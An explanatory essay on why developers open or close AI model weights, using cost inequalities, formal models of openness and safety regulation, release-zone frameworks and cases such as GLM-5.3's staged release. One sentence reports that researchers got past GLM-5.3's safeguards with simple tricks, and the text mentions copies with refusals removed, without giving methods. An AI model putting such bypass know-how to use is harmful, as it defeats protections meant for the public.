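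Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure these motives. They scored 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI on six aspects of openness, such as the licence and disclosure of training data. They also counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model every month. The immediate benefits of openness were less than half of its immediate costs, so they conclude that companies were counting on later gains. For every 100 more developers who built on a model, its successor scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1, which is a large difference given that the median model scored 0.17.

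Jamison and Yu inferred what openness cost these companies from the companies' choices rather than observing it directly, assuming that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness. If a company published because it believed in open science or wanted to please its government, their method could count that motive as expected future profit.

They also found that openness does less to attract developers to better models. The estimated effect of openness on adoption is

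6.45 − 14.92 × quality

It is clearly positive for the median model, falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43, and is negative for the best model in the data, whose quality is 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that few people can run the best models themselves, so they gain little from having the weights. If so, companies should close their models as they approach the frontier. But the data end in October 2025, and Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about two months behind the best closed model.

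### The decision as an inequality

A developer that cares only about money will publish a model if

gains from publishing > lost API revenue + added compliance cost + added expected liability

A duty affects the decision to release only through the cost that release adds. If the duty costs the same whether or not the weights are public, it gives the developer no reason to prefer either option.

Suppose a medium-sized developer expects to gain $10 million from publishing its model: $6 million from cloud sales, $2 million from publicity and $2 million from outside improvements. It would lose $9 million in API revenue and face a 2% chance of paying $100 million for harm done with a modified copy, an expected liability of $2 million. Publishing would leave it $1 million worse off, so it keeps the model closed. The table adds four rules one at a time, with the earlier rules still in force.

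| Rule | Change | Net gain from publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −$1.0 million | Closed |
| Closed models need documentation costing $2 million, open ones do not | +$2.0 million | +$1.0 million | Open |
| Every model needs a safety test costing $3 million | None | +$1.0 million | Open |
| Open models also need a $1.5 million test with their refusals removed | −$1.5 million | −$0.5 million | Closed |
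| A safe harbour halves the expected liability | +$1.0 million | +$0.5 million | Open |

The $3 million test does not affect whether this developer publishes, but it could stop a smaller developer from building a model at all. A start-up that expected its model to earn $2 million in total would lose money whether or not it published the weights.

Rules of this size matter only to developers whose open and closed plans are worth about the same. A company that would lose $1 billion of API revenue by publishing its weights will not do so to save $2 million on documents. A chip maker with no API revenue to lose would publish at every step in the table, because its net gain never falls below $8 million.

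The inequality leaves out harm to people who cannot sue, unless the company cares about it for other reasons. It also leaves out the benefits to users. A developer can therefore make the right decision for itself and still release a model that does others more harm than good, or withhold one that would benefit them overall.

### What formal models predict

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar choice as a game between a developer and a firm that fine-tunes its model. Openness ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A regulator sets the level at which a model counts as open source and imposes a cost on models below it. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue, the developer decides how open to make the model, and the fine-tuning firm decides how much to improve it.

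In their model, the developer opens up to the required level only if

p > θ × [(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]

Here p is the cost the regulator imposes on closed models, and θ is the required level of openness. The finished model's performance, α₁, also stands for its revenue. The developer gives up its share of that revenue, δ, but gains in reputation, ε, and saves on hosting, c. The last term, α₀, is performance before fine-tuning, which the researchers also use as the cost of making the model fully open.

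For example, let both performance figures be 1, δ 0.5, ε 0.15 and c 0.01. If the regulator asks for an openness of 0.5, the developer complies only if p is more than

0.5 × [(0.5 − 0.15 − 0.01) × 1 + 1] = 0.67

or 67% of the model's revenue. If the regulator asks for half as much openness, the required penalty is also half as large, about 34% of revenue. An easier standard can therefore produce more openness than a strict one that developers prefer to ignore.

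If the penalty is too small relative to the strictness of the openness standard, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and both the developer and the company that fine-tunes the model earn less. If the standard and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market. For a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because openness lets the second company improve it substantially. For a strong model, more openness mostly moves money from the developer to the companies that fine-tune it. Qiu and colleagues warn that developers of strong models may treat penalties as a business expense.

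These results fit the common pattern in which a company keeps its best model closed and opens a weaker one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. But the penalties in the example are so large mainly because Qiu and colleagues assume that making a model fully open costs as much as the unimproved model would earn. Uploading files costs far less, though they also include documentation and safety work. Their game has only one developer, so no rival can pressure it to release by publishing first. The game also treats openness as generally good and leaves out misuse, so it may help in working out how to get more open models, but not in deciding whether a particular one should be open.

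Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the firm that fine-tunes the model, or for both. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more. The developer first pays to bring the model to a safety level β₀, and the second firm then pays to raise it to β₁:

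developer's profit = δβ₁ − β₀²

fine-tuner's profit = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The table uses the minimum levels from the paper's examples and assumes that the two companies split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5).

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
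| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the fine-tuner only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule that covers only the fine-tuner makes the product slightly less safe. The developer knows that the fine-tuner must reach a safety level of 0.49 anyway, so it spends nothing on safety. When the rule covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Without a binding rule, they would not reach this result, because once the developer has paid for its part, the fine-tuner would earn more by doing less than it promised.

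Laufer and colleagues prove that, given costs of this form, a minimum safety level for the fine-tuner alone can reduce safety whenever both companies get some of the revenue. This happens when the minimum is just below the level the companies would have reached without a rule. A minimum at or above that level cannot reduce safety.

The theorem applies less well to free downloads. A shop that gets a model from Hugging Face usually pays the developer nothing, so they share no revenue. In the simple game, such a developer would spend nothing on safety with or without the rule. The game also assumes that customers pay for safety, and that a regulator can measure it as a single number and enforce the minimum perfectly. The theorem applies most clearly to a developer that earns money from its customers' success, for example through hosting fees. If the law puts duties only on those customers, the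 developer can leave the safety work to them, and small firms are the least able to do it.

### Choices between open and closed

A developer that considers full publication too risky or too expensive can choose a staged release. It may first give the model to vetted testers, then sell access through an API, and finally publish the weights. The delay postpones the danger of public weights but does little to reduce it unless, in the meantime, defenders fix flaws in their software, the developer improves the safeguards, or a rival releases an equal model.

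Another choice is to open the model only to approved people. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, compare this to the UK Biobank and the American genetics database dbGaP, which release sensitive data only to researchers who meet their security standards. The difficulty is that one careless or dishonest recipient is enough for a leak, as Meta found with the first LLaMA. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does so is

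1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers run their experiments on the model inside a controlled system and never receive the file. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to pay to build, staff and monitor such systems. A developer that publishes weights to save on hosting may not want to pay for one. Small firms would also gain little, because a company that handles bookings for dentists, for example, is unlikely to qualify as a credentialed researcher.

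Many developers keep their best model closed and open a smaller or older one. Waiting can reverse the decision in the earlier example. After a year, customers may be moving to newer models, so publishing would cost the developer only $4 million in API revenue instead of $9 million. If the gains have also fallen, from $10 million to $7 million, and the expected liability is still $2 million, publishing at that point leaves the developer $1 million better off. The release probably also adds less danger, because other developers have caught up. Using last year's model makes little difference to a firm that sorts invoices, but it may seriously hurt a start-up that competes on the quality of its model.

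A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The release stays open, but the model is slightly worse at work that is also useful to defenders.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones before release. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way for users to report problems. A model qualifies for this zone only if the risk is acceptable for both the original and any versions others might make from it, including ones without safeguards.

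A yellow-zone model is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further precautions. The options include a staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, approved downloads for particular uses, and an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, where a model crosses a "red line" in a field such as biological weapons or hacking, the developer suspends or postpones the release and re-evaluates the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after it has been published, other people have to limit the damage.

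To choose the zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four together rather than testing each separately. They set a lower threshold for the higher zones when a model is open, so a capability that is acceptable behind an API may put the same model in a higher zone if the developer wants to publish it.

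Such a judgment can take account of circumstances that a fixed test would miss, but it also gives a developer that wants to publish its model wide latitude to reach a convenient answer. The framework's zone table doesn't give a number at which yellow turns into red, and Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes some of the most capable open models. A small firm downloading a yellow-zone model would have to trust the developer that the precautions were enough.

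Özcan and colleagues want bodies outside the company to provide the standards. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on risk thresholds and test methods, with help from experts in fields such as biology. Developers would release a model more openly the safer they could show it to be. Most systems would remain open, but the most dangerous might never qualify for any open tier.

Two models from 2025 have been used to illustrate the need for common standards. Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. This does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, because a general index is not a good measure of whether a model can help people make weapons. It does show that each company was using its own standard.

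### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as their example of the yellow zone's methods. Z.AI presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and its safeguards needed more work. Vetted security partners tested it first. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that the API opened to customers on 19 August at the same price as GLM-5.2. Z.AI missed its announced date for the weights and published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A separate version, GLM-5.3-Flash, was already available for download the day before (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)).

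The safety explanation is credible. By Z.AI's figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests how well it can find them, it scored 84.5, just above the closed Claude Fable 5. But the extra work on safeguards seems to have achieved little, because Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple tricks.

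The delay also had commercial value. For nine days Z.AI sold access to a model that no competitor could host, and TMTPost asked whether a stronger model would finally bring in money. Z.AI then released the weights under a licence written for this model instead of the MIT licence. A company that cared only about revenue might have done the same, but it would have had more reason to wait months than two weeks.

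The Chinese government may also have influenced the delay. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from early July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI and discussed limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Z.AI withheld GLM-5.3's weights about five weeks later, which makes official pressure possible, but the government had issued no rule and Z.AI still published the weights. Safety, money and politics could each explain the two-week delay, so it is unclear from this release which mattered most.

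### Meta's changes of course

Meta has moved between restricting and publishing its model weights. It limited the first LLaMA to approved researchers, then published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues still described Meta's support for open weights as consistent and ideological. In 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It also has an open model, Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites as an example of a model that runs on a personal device.

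The inequality offers a plausible commercial explanation. If Meta now hopes to earn money from its best models, publishing them would give up more revenue than it did in 2024, while releasing a small model still brings publicity and gives up little. Regulation is a less obvious cause, because California's law imposes similar requirements on open and closed models, and the EU's open-source exemptions do not cover the most capable ones. But this is an outsider's guess, since the same changes could reflect new managers, safety concerns or disappointment with Llama 4, and Meta's release history is not enough to tell which.

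### Chinese companies and an uncertain policy

Chinese companies have also held models back when no published rule required it. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API, but in September Hedlin listed the later Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. This looks more like a product-by-product choice than a permanent change of policy. Moonshot's planned delay with Kimi K3 was less than two weeks.

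Outsiders disagree about how far the Chinese government will go. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described officials as converging on three tiers. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would have to stay in China.

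The October draft export controls made this prediction more plausible. When CNAS introduced its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that month, it described the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The shift remains uncertain, because the draft makes concessions to open-source releases and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The Chinese government also has reasons to keep allowing open releases. Cheung and Wang say open weights help to make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a common model to design for. These gains go to the country, so they may count for little in a company's decision. A government that wants them can encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise keep closed. It can also block a release the company wants.

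The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo probably forfeit the EU's open-source relief, so they offer a rough test of how much developers value legal exemptions. If, for example, such a licence preserves $3 million in fees and the relief is worth $2 million, the developer is $1 million better off giving up the relief. Moonshot and Amazon may have made this calculation, or they may have expected no relief because their models were too large, or not considered Europe at all. To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers would need to compare similar developers on either side of a legal threshold, before and after a rule took effect. The known releases are too few and too different for such a comparison.

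### Five rules compared

The inequality helps predict what each kind of rule would do, though the size of the effects is uncertain. Requiring tests only for frontier models would affect few developers, and those who can afford to train such a model can usually afford the test. The requirement would reduce danger only if testers removed the model's refusals before testing it and someone could stop the release of a model that failed. Requiring tests for every model would mostly burden people whose models add little risk. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, so even a $100 test for each would cost over $300 million. The shop that fine-tuned a model to sort its messages would keep the model private rather than pay for a test.

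Making people who modify a model liable for harm would mostly affect firms that are easy to identify, not the anonymous people who publish uncensored versions. A small software supplier might switch to a closed model whose developer accepts some responsibility. The finding that regulation can backfire concerns minimum standards, not lawsuits, but liability for modifiers could similarly tempt a developer to leave safety work to the firms that fine-tune its model.

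A ban on Chinese models would give American developers reasons both to keep their models closed and to release them. With fewer cheap Chinese models on the market, a closed model could earn more, so its developer would give up more revenue by publishing the weights. But an American open model could also win the users that the Chinese ones had lost. Brookings warns that domestic rules which penalise open weights would favour closed systems and leave the lead in open models to other countries. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Public money could support this without weakening any safety duty. In the first example, a $2 million grant tied to a safety test would have the same effect on the developer's decision as the $2 million exemption.

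| Rule | Likely effect on releases | Small firms' choice of models | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only frontier models | Delays or stops a few of the most capable | Almost unchanged for small models; the best open model may arrive later | Largest reduction, if tests cover modified versions and can stop a release |
| Testing all models | Many small developers stop publishing; large companies continue | Far fewer specialised models | Little more than testing frontier models alone |
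| Liability for modifiers | Fewer published derivative models; little change in original releases | More reliance on finished products and closed models | Uncertain; more careful firms, but perhaps less careful developers |
| Exemption for openness | More releases from developers near break-even; little effect at the frontier | Wider, especially under permissive licences | Small increase if the most capable models do not qualify |
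| Ban by country of origin | Foreign releases continue; effect on domestic ones unclear | Loses many of the strongest and cheapest open models | Little reduction in misuse; some protection against planted flaws |
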